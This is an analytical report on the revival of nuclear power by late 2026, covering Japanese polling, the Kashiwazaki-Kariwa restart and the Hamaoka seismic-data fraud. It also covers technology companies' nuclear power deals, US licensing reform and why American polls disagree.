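The newspaper Asahi Shimbun has asked in polls since 2013 whether idle reactors should restart. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* gives the results up to 2023, the Asahi Shimbun gives the 2024 results, and RIA Novosti's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) gives the latest.

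| Asahi poll | For restarts | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2021 | about 30% | 50–60% |
| February 2022 | 38% | 47% |
| February 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| February 2024 | 50% | 35% |
| February 2026 | 51% | 35% |

On this question, supporters overtook opponents between February 2022 and February 2023. Other polls suggest the change came early in that period. Free Malaysia Today's *Most Japanese back nuclear power for first time since Fukushima* (2022) reported that 53 percent were in favor in a March 2022 poll by the business daily Nikkei, the first majority since the accident. But Nikkei asked about restarting reactors if their safety could be assured, which makes it easier to agree. A Jiji poll in July 2022 found 48 percent for restarts and 28 percent against.

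Energy prices are a likely cause of the rise in support. In the 2023 Asahi poll, 81 percent said that rising energy costs since the invasion of Ukraine had become a greater burden on their lives. But support had begun to rise a little earlier. It was already about eight points above its usual level in the February 2022 poll, which took place around the time of the invasion, before the main effects on Japanese bills.

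Support has not grown since 2023. Opposition fell by seven points over the next year, but many former opponents seem to have become undecided rather than supportive. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) shows a similar pattern. Support had slipped to 45 percent and opposition to 26 percent, while the share with no opinion had risen from 24 to 29 percent. Nagata's *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy* (2026) describes the same trend in a survey that a pro-nuclear foundation has run since 2006. About a third of respondents answered "don't know" when asked about the future use of nuclear power, the highest share so far. The increase was largest among people aged 24 and under.

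Asahi's polls nevertheless show young adults as the strongest supporters of restarts, with 73 percent of those under 30 in favor in 2024 and 66 percent in 2026. The two results may be compatible, since it is easier to approve of using an existing reactor than to decide how much nuclear power a country should have. Support also differed greatly by sex. In 2024, 64 percent of men favored restarts, while 36 percent of women were in favor and 42 percent opposed.

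The 2024 poll also tested how firm the new support was. A strong earthquake had hit the Noto Peninsula on New Year's Day and damaged equipment at the idle Shika nuclear plant. In the poll six weeks later, supporters of restarts still led opponents by 15 points.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was the hardest plant to restart because its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also ran Fukushima Daiichi. The plant, in Niigata Prefecture on the Sea of Japan coast, has seven reactors with a capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts, more than any other nuclear plant in the world. Its electricity goes mainly to the Tokyo area, so Niigata residents live with the risk of an accident but mostly use another company's power. They also had their own reasons to distrust TEPCO, which admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records and whose Niigata plant caught fire in a 2007 earthquake.

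TEPCO applied in 2013 to restart the two newest reactors, units 6 and 7, and the NRA cleared their basic design in December 2017. Security failures then delayed the restart. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room, and TEPCO later admitted that intrusion detectors had been out of order in several places. In April 2021 the NRA banned the company from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented a restart. The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023.

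TEPCO loaded fuel into unit 7 in 2024, before it had Niigata's consent. Governor Hideyo Hanazumi had promised to consult residents before deciding but had not said how. Campaigners collected about 143,000 signatures for a prefectural referendum, and the assembly rejected the proposal in April 2025. Unit 7's deadline for its anti-terrorism facility was that October, so TEPCO switched to unit 6, which had a later deadline, and loaded fuel there in June.

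To win residents over, TEPCO offered Niigata Prefecture 100 billion yen (roughly $650 million) over ten years, and the national industry ministry paid for advertisements about energy and nuclear power between November 2024 and February 2025. *施策効果等についての調査ご報告書* (読売広告社, 2025) describes a follow-up survey that asked 576 Niigata residents whether the advertisements had changed their minds.

In a survey by the prefecture in autumn 2025, about 60 percent of residents did not think the conditions for a restart were in place, and nearly 70 percent worried about TEPCO running the plant. Some may have been willing to accept a restart with better evacuation roads or a different operator, so the results don't prove that a majority opposed any restart. But they were much less favorable than the national polls.

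Hanazumi consented to the restart in November. He asked the prefectural assembly for a vote of confidence instead of calling a referendum or an election, and the assembly passed it on December 22 while about 300 protesters stood outside. One opposing member called the vote a "political settlement" that ignored residents, according to The Star's *Clear path for nuclear comeback* (2025). Hanazumi still hoped Japan could eventually rely less on nuclear power. His position was close to the reluctant acceptance that British researchers had described two decades earlier.

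In return for its agreement, Niigata had secured commitments from the national government on seven matters, including shelters and evacuation routes. 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026) reports that by November 2026 work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, but the government had not finished any of the 88 planned improvements to evacuation routes. By then the reactor had been running for months. Once a prefecture has consented to a restart, it loses most of its power to make the government keep such promises.

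TEPCO started unit 6 on the evening of January 21, 2026, but suspended the startup the next morning after an alarm sounded (Nuclear News, *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6*, 2026). It tried again on February 9, and commercial operation began on April 16, about seven weeks later than planned. In October the reactor produced just over a million megawatt-hours, slightly exceeding its official capacity, as reactors can when cold seawater makes their turbines more efficient. A gas plant would have burned roughly two tanker loads of liquefied gas to produce the same amount. The EIA expects nuclear output like this to replace mainly gas, which made a third of Japan's electricity in 2024 (*Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation*, 2026).

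Unit 7 remains shut. It missed the October 13, 2025 deadline for its anti-terrorism facility and cannot run until TEPCO finishes the facility, which the company had expected to complete in August 2029. On November 26, 2026, TEPCO announced a delay because builders had left uneven concrete in some of the main structures, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026). The company gave no new date. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) puts the delay at more than a year.

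Unit 6 lacks the same facility but can keep operating because the NRA changed the deadline again in September 2026. The five years now begin at the final check before a reactor enters service, not at the approval of its construction plans. This moved unit 6's deadline from September 2029 to April 2031. RYT9 (2026) reported that the change also saved Onagawa 2 from shutting down in December 2026. The NRA had now given utilities more time twice, a rare exception to the regulatory ratchet. It did not extend the 2026 change to reactors that had already missed their deadline, so unit 6 runs without the facility while another reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa has to wait for it. Unit 6 may still miss its new deadline, since TEPCO's provisional completion date was September 2031 even before it found the bad concrete.

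### The Hamaoka data

The most serious setback for the restart program came from Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility. Its only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, is about 200 kilometers west of Tokyo, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The government asked Chubu to shut the plant down in May 2011, and Chubu applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart units 3 and 4.

Chubu had to calculate the strongest shaking that an earthquake could cause at the site. The result for a single earthquake scenario varies with the assumptions, and Chubu told the NRA that it had accounted for this by simulating 20 sets of seismic waves and using the one closest to their average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had instead picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others that made it look average. Jiji Press'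 *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) notes that a lower estimate could save a great deal of money and construction time.

A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208. The manipulation had begun by 2012. Senior managers dismissed concerns that employees raised in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The committee did not link the president or chairman directly to the fraud, but it concluded that top management had put heavy pressure on the staff responsible and harshly reprimanded them for delays in the review.

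In 2023 the NRA broadly accepted Chubu's estimate of the shaking, and it learned of the fraud only from an outside tip in February 2025. Chubu kept submitting manipulated data even after officials began questioning it that May, and the manipulated data affected 69 of the 225 assessments, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). The company admitted the problem publicly in January 2026. In September its president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw both applications.

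The affair weakens the argument that Japan's new safety reviews deserve the public's trust. An expert regulator had years to examine the application but did not detect the fraud, and the reactors might have restarted if nobody had informed on the company. The reviews did last long enough for the truth to come out before either reactor restarted. The case also shows why it can be hard to counter public suspicion with measurements of risk, since utilities supply much of the underlying data.

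The Asahi poll of February 2026, about six weeks after the company's admission, found the same national support for restarts as in 2023. But most of the details came out later, and local trust matters more for Hamaoka than national opinion. Masaru Shimomura, mayor of the host city of Omaezaki, said that if the data were unreliable "then everything is shaken", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*.

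Chubu still intends to apply again after reforming itself, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) lists the penalties Chubu announced on November 26, which include asking the retired former chairman to voluntarily return half of six months' pay.

### Targets for new reactors

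On July 31, 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government revised its nuclear guidelines to include the first targets since Fukushima for replacing old reactors. It wants two to five new reactors by the 2040s and a total of 11 to 14 by the 2050s. The Cabinet Secretariat's reasons include growing electricity demand and tension in the Middle East.

The targets come from a short calculation, which an anti-nuclear research group sets out in CNIC's *時間は巻き戻せない* (2026). The government assumes that Japan will generate 1.1 to 1.2 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, that reactors will supply 20 percent of it, and that they will produce 70 percent of what they could if they ran at full power all year. For the lower demand figure, the capacity needed is:

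(1.1 trillion × 0.2) ÷ (24 × 365 × 0.7) ≈ 35.9 million kilowatts

The higher figure requires 39.1 million kilowatts. The government expects to be 2.2 to 5.5 million kilowatts short in the 2040s, so it is counting on almost 34 million from reactors that Japan already has or is building. That is about the capacity of all 33 operable reactors, fewer than half of which have restarted, so the government seems to assume that nearly every idle reactor will restart.

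The assumption of 70 percent output, by contrast, raises the estimated shortfall. American reactors average more than 90 percent. If Japanese reactors reached just 80 percent, the shortfall in the 2040s would shrink to less than one reactor. Better use of existing reactors could therefore replace most of the first target, though Japan would still need seven to ten reactors by the 2050s as its fleet ages.

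Utilities have welcomed the targets more readily than they have committed money. A new reactor in Japan takes about 20 years from the start of construction and can cost trillions of yen, or well over $10 billion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Because Japan opened its electricity market fully to competition in 2016, utilities can't be sure of recovering that cost from their customers. In July 2026, parliament passed a law that allows public financing for replacement projects. Kansai Electric has begun geological surveys for a possible reactor at its Mihama plant, though these don't oblige it to build one, and another reactor has been proposed at Sendai.

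Japan also has no permanent disposal site for its most dangerous waste. Its policy is to reprocess spent fuel at a plant in the northern village of Rokkasho and bury what remains. The plant has been under construction since 1993, and its owner has postponed completion more than two dozen times, so spent fuel keeps accumulating, mostly at the reactors. Only four municipalities have accepted even the first stage of surveys for a burial site, most recently Ogasawara, which administers the remote Pacific island of Minamitorishima. In August 2026 the government asked a fifth, the city of Hitachiomiya, to take part.

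The industry is also short of people. Only 177 students enrolled in nuclear courses in 2024, compared with 317 before the accident and 673 at the peak in the early 1990s. The first replacement reactor is not due until at least 16 years after the 2024 students enrolled.

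## Technology companies as buyers of nuclear power, 2024 to 2026

The electricity demand expected from artificial intelligence gave Japanese politicians one more reason to accept reactors. In the United States, the companies behind that demand began paying for nuclear power. They are the hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centers, chiefly Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. In *Beyond the Hype*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton and Schuessler (2026) counted announced deals for about 13 gigawatts by June 2026, equal to about an eighth of the capacity of all American reactors.

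Technology companies have agreed to buy power from plants that already run, pay to revive closed plants, and back designs that no company has yet built commercially. These deals differ greatly in how much new electricity they can add and how soon.

### Why data centers want reactors, and how a contract helps

The computers in a data center run day and night, and their chips are expensive and lose value quickly, so every hour without power is costly. A data center that draws a steady 1,000 megawatts uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year. A reactor of the same size, running at 90 percent of its capacity, would produce 7.9 million megawatt-hours with almost no carbon emissions, which matters to companies that have promised to cut theirs. Solar farms would need almost four times the reactor's capacity to produce as much electricity in a year, plus storage for the night.

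A data center can run without its own reactor because the grid mixes power from many plants. But constant low-carbon electricity is scarce, and an existing reactor already has the grid connection that a new power plant may wait years for.

The usual contract is a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term commitment to buy a generator's electricity, or the clean-energy credits attached to it, on agreed terms. It protects a reactor's owner from the kind of price drop that closed Kewaunee in 2013. With a buyer committed for 20 years, the owner can predict its income, and lenders will finance repairs, a license extension or a restart.

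Constellation is spending about $1.6 billion to restart its 835-megawatt Three Mile Island Unit 1, which would produce about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year. Repaying that sum over 20 years at 7 percent interest would take $151 million a year, or $23 per megawatt-hour. Adding Lazard's estimate of $29 for running an existing plant brings the total to $52, compared with at least $129 for electricity from a new one. The real figure is probably higher because a site with one reactor costs more to run than average, but a restart would still be far cheaper than new construction.

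### Buying from plants that already run

In June 2025 Meta signed a 20-year power purchase agreement for 1,121 megawatts from Constellation's Clinton plant in Illinois, which had been heading for closure in 2027 for financial reasons. Constellation still sells the plant's electricity to the regional market, while Meta buys the clean-energy credits, which let it count the plant's carbon-free output toward its climate target. Because of this income, Constellation decided to keep the plant open and seek a 20-year license renewal.

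How much nuclear generation Meta's deal preserved depends on whether the Clinton plant would have closed without it. Clinton's Illinois subsidy was about to end, so the threat of closure was credible. But power prices were rising, and a federal tax credit already supported reactors when prices were low. If Clinton would have stayed open anyway, Meta bought the right to claim existing clean power while its data centers added to demand.

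Amazon first wanted to connect a data center directly to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Federal energy regulators rejected the arrangement in November 2024 because it could have shifted costs onto other customers, not because of the reactors. In June 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, announced a new contract that sends the power through the ordinary grid. The supply rises to 1.9 gigawatts by 2032, and the contract runs until 2042.

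Other contracts pay for uprates, which increase a working reactor's output through better turbines, steam generators and controls. In January 2026 Meta agreed to buy 2,176 megawatts of existing output from plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania owned by the power company Vistra, along with 433 megawatts from uprates.

Two more commitments to uprates followed that autumn. On September 30, Constellation announced a 20-year contract with Amazon that supports 190 extra megawatts at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). Days later, Google agreed to support 890 megawatts of uprates at 11 Constellation reactors, at a cost of more than $4.3 billion. Constellation expects to finish the first of these uprates by 2028. Google will also buy 2,700 megawatts from the company's existing plants for 15 years.

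World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) lists several smaller agreements. In one, Google agreed to buy up to half the output of Finland's Loviisa plant, which helps the owner pay to keep the plant open until 2050. In Wisconsin, the software company Oracle offered to take part of the output of the Point Beach plant and cover about $300 million in rising costs that local customers would otherwise pay. State regulators still had to approve the offer.

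### Reviving closed reactors

Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy the full output of Three Mile Island Unit 1 for 20 years. Constellation had closed Unit 1, the plant's undamaged reactor, in 2019 because it was losing money.

Owners are trying to revive two other American plants, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa. All three plants had begun decommissioning. The Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began that process. Reactors have, however, restarted after long outages, notably in Japan.

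| Plant | Capacity | Closed | Federal loan, up to | Technology buyer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | 805 MW | 2022 | $1.5 billion | None | Fuel loaded, reactor not started |
| Three Mile Island 1 (Crane) | 835 MW | 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft | Preparing to restart in 2027 |
| Duane Arnold | 615 MW | 2020 | $1.9 billion | Google | Preparing to restart by early 2029 |

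None of the three had delivered any electricity since its closure.

Palisades is the furthest along. Holtec bought it in 2022 to dismantle it but soon announced a plan to restart it. Michigan officials encouraged the change and provided state money because they wanted to keep the jobs and the electricity. The Biden administration approved the federal loan in 2024, and the Trump administration kept paying it out.

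Holtec began loading fuel at the Palisades reactor in late August 2026 but stopped in September after one fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, tilted inside the reactor. *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (Combs, 2026) reports that federal regulators let the company retrieve the assembly in October and that the project continued despite safety findings about the plant's work environment. Holtec lifted the assembly out with a machine that took two weeks to design and build.

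In late October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright predicted that Palisades could restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, 2026, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*). It had not restarted by November 30, when all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor was in "cold shutdown", with its cooling water at ordinary pressure and below 93 degrees Celsius. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), Holtec still has to test the control and safety systems, heat and pressurize the cooling water, start a chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

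At Three Mile Island, federal energy regulators approved a transfer of 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from another power plant in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, finished its environmental review and found that a restart would have no significant impact. Constellation had also applied for an exemption and three license amendments that would let the reactor run until 2034, and it plans to seek an extension to 2054. Without the extension, the license would cover only seven years of the 20-year contract. Constellation says the work is ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

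Duane Arnold closed in August 2020, two months earlier than planned, after a windstorm damaged it. Replacing its power with cheaper sources, including wind, was expected to save Iowa customers $300 million. Google's 25-year contract, announced in October 2025, made the reactor worth restarting, and Iowa's utility regulator approved the project in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). The project still needed federal approval that September, when *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* (Stan, 2026) described the new federal loan.

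Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticizes the nuclear industry, told the Associated Press that owners could make these plants safe to run if they spent enough, but that they are not doing so. He points out that engineers designed most American reactors for the natural disasters of the 1970s and 1980s, and that climate change is making extreme weather worse. Duane Arnold closed in August 2020, weeks earlier than planned, after a windstorm damaged its cooling towers.

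### Backing designs not yet built

The first plant under Google's agreement with Kairos Power, a California reactor developer, is Hermes 2, a small reactor that Kairos is developing at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and expects to start operating in 2030. Molten salt, rather than water, will cool the reactor. Because the salt stays liquid at very high temperatures without high pressure, the reactor doesn't need the thick steel vessel of a conventional plant. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, will buy up to 50 megawatts for the grid that serves Google's data centers in Tennessee and Alabama.

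Google and Kairos plan to reach 500 megawatts by 2035 with further plants. Kairos will build and operate them, and Google will buy the electricity. This leaves most of the construction risk with Kairos, because the buyer in such an agreement generally pays only when the plant delivers electricity. The agreement can still help Kairos raise money by showing investors that it has a customer.

Amazon has taken more risk by investing in a reactor developer, because it could lose its money if the design fails. In 2024 it joined a $500 million funding round for X-energy, which designs small modular reactors, and later investment raised the total to $700 million. The two companies and a public utility plan to start building four 80-megawatt reactors near Richland, Washington, by 2030. Later additions could bring the site to almost 1 gigawatt by 2039.

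Meta made the largest commitments of this kind in January 2026, alongside its contract with Vistra. Its agreement with TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, could support eight sodium-cooled reactors of 345 megawatts each. Meta initially supports only two, which could deliver power as early as 2032, and has rights to energy from the other six by 2035. Its agreement with Oklo backs a 1.2-gigawatt site in Ohio, which would need 16 of Oklo's 75-megawatt reactors to reach full capacity by 2034.

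These promises depend on factories, fuel supplies and trained workers that hardly exist yet. Several of the designs need uranium enriched further than ordinary reactor fuel, and the rules for producing and transporting it are still incomplete. Google has agreed to develop three 600-megawatt sites with the company Elementl before anyone has chosen a reactor for them.

### What the 13 gigawatts consist of

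Pendleton and Schuessler divide the announced capacity into 6.9 gigawatts of PPAs and 6.1 gigawatts of partnerships with developers. But this is a poor guide to how much new electricity the deals will bring, because the PPAs include both reactors that have run for decades and Kairos plants that don't exist. Sorting the same deals by the state of the reactors gives a clearer picture:

| Source of the promised power | Approximate capacity |
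|---|---|
| Reactors already running | 5.2 GW |
| Uprates at running reactors | 0.4 GW |
| Restart of Three Mile Island 1 | 0.8 GW |
| New designs | 6.6 GW |

The last row includes all 500 megawatts of the Kairos program, as the Carnegie total seems to do. Only about 1.3 gigawatts would be additional power from proven reactors. The count leaves out Google's contract with Duane Arnold and came before the autumn's deals with Constellation. Together, the contract and the deals add roughly 4 gigawatts, but 2.7 gigawatts of that already reaches the grid.

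If every project in the count succeeded, the reactors would produce about 102 terawatt-hours a year, less than a fifth of the 560 terawatt-hours that Pendleton and Schuessler use as a mid-range estimate of data-center demand in 2035. They also note that American developers planned to add 43.4 gigawatts of solar power in 2026 alone, more than three times the nuclear total. Comparing capacity understates nuclear power's output relative to solar, because solar farms average only about a quarter of their maximum output. Even so, the solar farms planned for 2026 would generate roughly as much electricity a year as all 13 gigawatts of nuclear power, and they would start sooner.

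Technology companies prefer buying nuclear power to owning plants mainly because of speed. A new nuclear plant usually takes 10 to 15 years from planning to operation. More than 700 American data centers were already under construction in March 2026, and companies need electricity for them within a few years. They are getting much of it from gas, including gas plants at the data centers.

Restarting or uprating existing reactors also costs less than building new ones. The restart of Three Mile Island costs about $1,900 per kilowatt and Google's uprates about $4,800, compared with around $16,000 for the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. A company that owned a project like Vogtle would have to pay for delays and overruns, while one that only bought its electricity could leave those costs to the utility.

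Pendleton and Schuessler also argue that the data-center race leaves little cash for reactors. Hyperscalers expected to spend over $700 billion on data centers in 2026, increasingly with borrowed money. But this argument seems less persuasive, because Vogtle cost about $35 billion over more than a decade, about 5 percent of what the companies planned to spend in that one year. They could afford a reactor, but it would be finished too late to help in the current race.

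Owning reactors would also make a technology company responsible for nuclear waste. Because the stigma covers the whole industry, accidents at other companies' plants could damage the owner's reputation. Microsoft said in 2024 that it did not intend to own or operate power plants.

### Did the buyers remove the stigma?

About two-thirds of the recovery in American support for nuclear energy came before Microsoft signed its contract in September 2024. Gallup found 44 percent in favor in 2016, 55 percent in 2023 and 61 percent in 2025. In 2022, California saved Diablo Canyon from closure and Holtec decided to try to restart Palisades. No technology company was behind either decision, and rural electricity cooperatives agreed to buy Palisades' power.

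The three plants closed early largely because their electricity was too expensive for the market, not because of public fear. Technology companies changed that by paying a premium for carbon-free power, and their contracts might have saved the plants even if public opinion had not changed since 2019.

Constellation did act as if some stigma remained when it renamed Three Mile Island Unit 1 the Crane Clean Energy Center, after Chris Crane, the late chief executive of its former parent company. Pendleton and Schuessler see this as a deliberate attempt to overcome the plant's history. The name also honors Crane, but an owner has much less reason to rename a plant people remember fondly. The experiment in which Americans chose more nuclear power when they couldn't see its name suggests that renaming might help, although Constellation was replacing the name "Three Mile Island" rather than the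 word "nuclear."

Local people still remember the accident despite the plant's new name. *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (The Express, 2026) describes a public meeting in July 2026 where federal officials were still trying to calm fears that came partly from memories of 1979. Emergency agencies and the five surrounding counties were preparing for a graded accident drill in February 2027. These fears did not delay the restart, which suggests that the stigma survived locally but had lost much of its political force.

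Technology companies may have strengthened a recovery that was already under way. When well-known companies sign 20-year contracts, politicians can defend reactors as a source of investment and jobs. A survey could test this by describing the same reactor restart to two randomly assigned groups and telling only one that Microsoft would buy the power. The effect could be negative, since many Americans blame data centers for higher electricity bills.

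### Faster licensing and the objection to it

The demand for electricity also strengthened the case for approving reactors faster. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on license renewals within about a year. Pendleton and Schuessler call it the most significant restructuring of reactor licensing since 1989. Other orders that month set 2030 targets of 5 gigawatts of uprates and ten large reactors under construction.

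The NRC completed more than 700 licensing actions in 2025, 90 percent of them ahead of schedule, while losing many staff. In March 2026 it finished Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. The older rules were written for water-cooled reactors, so a company with a salt-cooled design had to seek exemptions from requirements that made no sense for it. Part 53 lets applicants show that their design keeps the risk of an accident low enough, whatever coolant it uses. The government also allowed the energy and defense departments to approve some experimental reactors themselves.

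These changes are an attempt to reverse the regulatory ratchet. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the changes endanger the public. They object most strongly to the government's reconsideration of two principles of radiation protection. The "linear no-threshold" model assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The "as low as reasonably achievable" principle requires operators to keep reducing doses even below the legal limit, as long as the effort is reasonable. Guerra and Khlaaf say that neither has a well-tested replacement.

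They also think the AI industry has created false urgency. In their view, politicians are using an alleged arms race to weaken the NRC's independence, and technology companies that invest in reactor developers have a conflict of interest. People would face more risk for the sake of AI systems whose benefit to them is unclear.

Supporters of the reforms reply that the old rules cost too much for the safety they provided. According to the executive order, the two radiation principles lack a sound scientific basis and can force plants to guard against doses below natural background levels. Evidence is unlikely to settle this soon, because any extra cancers from very low doses are too few to detect. Regulators can reasonably keep both principles as a precaution, but excessive caution can also do harm, as the deaths in the Fukushima evacuation showed.

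The timing of the reforms also weakens the claim that AI caused them. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the rules that became Part 53. In June 2024, three months before Microsoft's contract, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed another law to speed up licensing. AI demand added pressure to a campaign that was already under way. Guerra and Khlaaf are right that AI became part of the justification, since the executive order names it among the industries that need the power.

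Their argument about who benefits is weaker for the largest contracts than for new designs. Clinton, Susquehanna and Three Mile Island all supply, or would supply, a shared grid. If Clinton had closed, other plants would have had to replace its output, and in most earlier American closures those plants burned gas or coal. But if a data center uses as much electricity as a restarted reactor produces, other customers have no more power than before.

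Guerra and Khlaaf also criticize plans to have language models draft licensing documents, which Microsoft and others promote as a way to save time. Writing a safety case is partly meant to make engineers reason through why a plant is safe. A model could produce a convincing document without anyone doing that work, and a small mistake might go unnoticed. Giving such systems access to sensitive nuclear data could also help people who want to build weapons. Guerra and Khlaaf go too far in saying that the approach cannot work, since engineers could check a model's draft as carefully as a colleague's. The danger is greater if the deadlines that encourage companies to use the software also leave reviewers less time to check its drafts.

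There is little evidence yet on whether faster licensing has made reactors less safe. The share of decisions that the NRC finished early measures speed, not the quality of its reviews, and plants licensed under Part 53 will need years to build an operating record. In Japan, an informant exposed the false earthquake data at Hamaoka about ten years after Chubu Electric first applied to restart the plant. If that review had faced an 18-month deadline, the reactors might already have been running for years by then.

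## What had changed by December 2026, and what had not

By December 2026 nuclear power had recovered most in public opinion, less in law and least in construction. Majorities in several rich democracies supported it and parliaments had repealed old bans, but Chinese and Russian companies were still building most of the world's new reactors.

### Why polls of Americans disagree

Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports 61 percent support for nuclear energy in March 2025, one point below the 2010 record. A year later, Gallup asked two other questions. *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power and 53 percent opposed a plant in their area. In May 2026, Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* found 77 percent in favor of nuclear energy.

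Much of the difference comes from wording. The 2025 question was about nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity", so a person who likes the existing reactors but wants no more of them could say yes. On the question about emphasis, the same person would probably choose "about the same", as 26 percent did. Only 25 percent wanted less emphasis. The 46 percent who wanted more is the highest share since that question began in 2013, up from 32 percent in 2019 (Gallup, 2026). Because the two questions differ, it is not a fall from 61 percent.

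Support is also lower in polls that let people avoid taking sides. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025), from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, compares four surveys. In the least favorable one, which the research firm Savanta ran in 23 states, 40 percent supported nuclear energy, 27 percent opposed it, and a third did neither. Among those who took a side, 60 percent were supporters, close to the 59 percent who favored more plants in Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), which offered only "favor" and "oppose" as choices.

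Support was lower when Pew Research Center asked whether the federal government should encourage nuclear power. In its *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats said it should, and there was no majority overall. Presumably some people who favor nuclear power don't want to subsidize it.

Bisconti's high figure is harder to explain, because the question is almost word for word the one Gallup asked in 2025, with the same four answers. Both pollsters used it that spring:

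| Poll | Strongly favor | Somewhat favor | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2025 | 29% | 32% | 20% | 15% |
| Bisconti, May–June 2025 | 29% | 43% | 22% | 6% |
| Bisconti, May 2026 | 30% | 47% | 18% | 5% |

The two 2025 polls found the same share of strong supporters, but Bisconti found far fewer strong opponents and more people mildly in favor. Bisconti's four answers add up to 100 percent, while about 4 percent of Gallup's respondents had no opinion. Excluding those respondents would raise overall support in Gallup's poll only to about 64 percent.

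The other eight points probably come from how the pollsters found and questioned people. Gallup telephones a random sample, while Bisconti draws on an online panel. Question order may matter too. In 2025 Bisconti's respondents rated the importance of reliability, affordability and clean air before the survey mentioned nuclear energy. Nuclear power's supporters claim all three as strengths, so thinking about them first could have made some people more likely to answer "somewhat favor".

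The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, set up these surveys in 1983 "to guide stakeholder communications", according to Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy*. That purpose affects which questions people hear, though it doesn't make their answers false. In 2026, for instance, 87 percent agreed with renewing the licenses of plants "that continue to meet federal safety standards", a condition that makes it hard to disagree.

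Trends in support are safer to use than levels, because each pollster repeats its own wording. Support for nuclear power rose 17 points in Gallup's polls between 2016 and 2025, and support for more plants rose 16 points in Pew's between 2020 and 2025. The rise may have stopped since then. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) found 58 percent in favor, up nine points since 2018 but unchanged since 2025, and Bisconti's 77 percent matches its 2024 figure.

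Much of the support is also weak. In Bisconti's 2026 poll, 65 percent of respondents chose one of the two "somewhat" answers. A year earlier, a single graph showing how steadily reactors run raised strong support from 29 to 44 percent within the same interview. An accident could reverse views that change this easily.

### Differences by sex, party and age

Men and women differ more over nuclear power than Republicans and Democrats do. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 61 percent of men wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 31 percent of women. Counting independents who lean toward either party, 52 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats wanted more. That 10-point gap between the parties compares with a 59-point gap on wind power.

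Pew's 2025 poll shows a similar pattern, with a 30-point gap between men and women and a 17-point gap between the parties. Gallup also found that 58 percent of people in households earning $100,000 or more wanted greater emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 35 percent in those earning less than $50,000.

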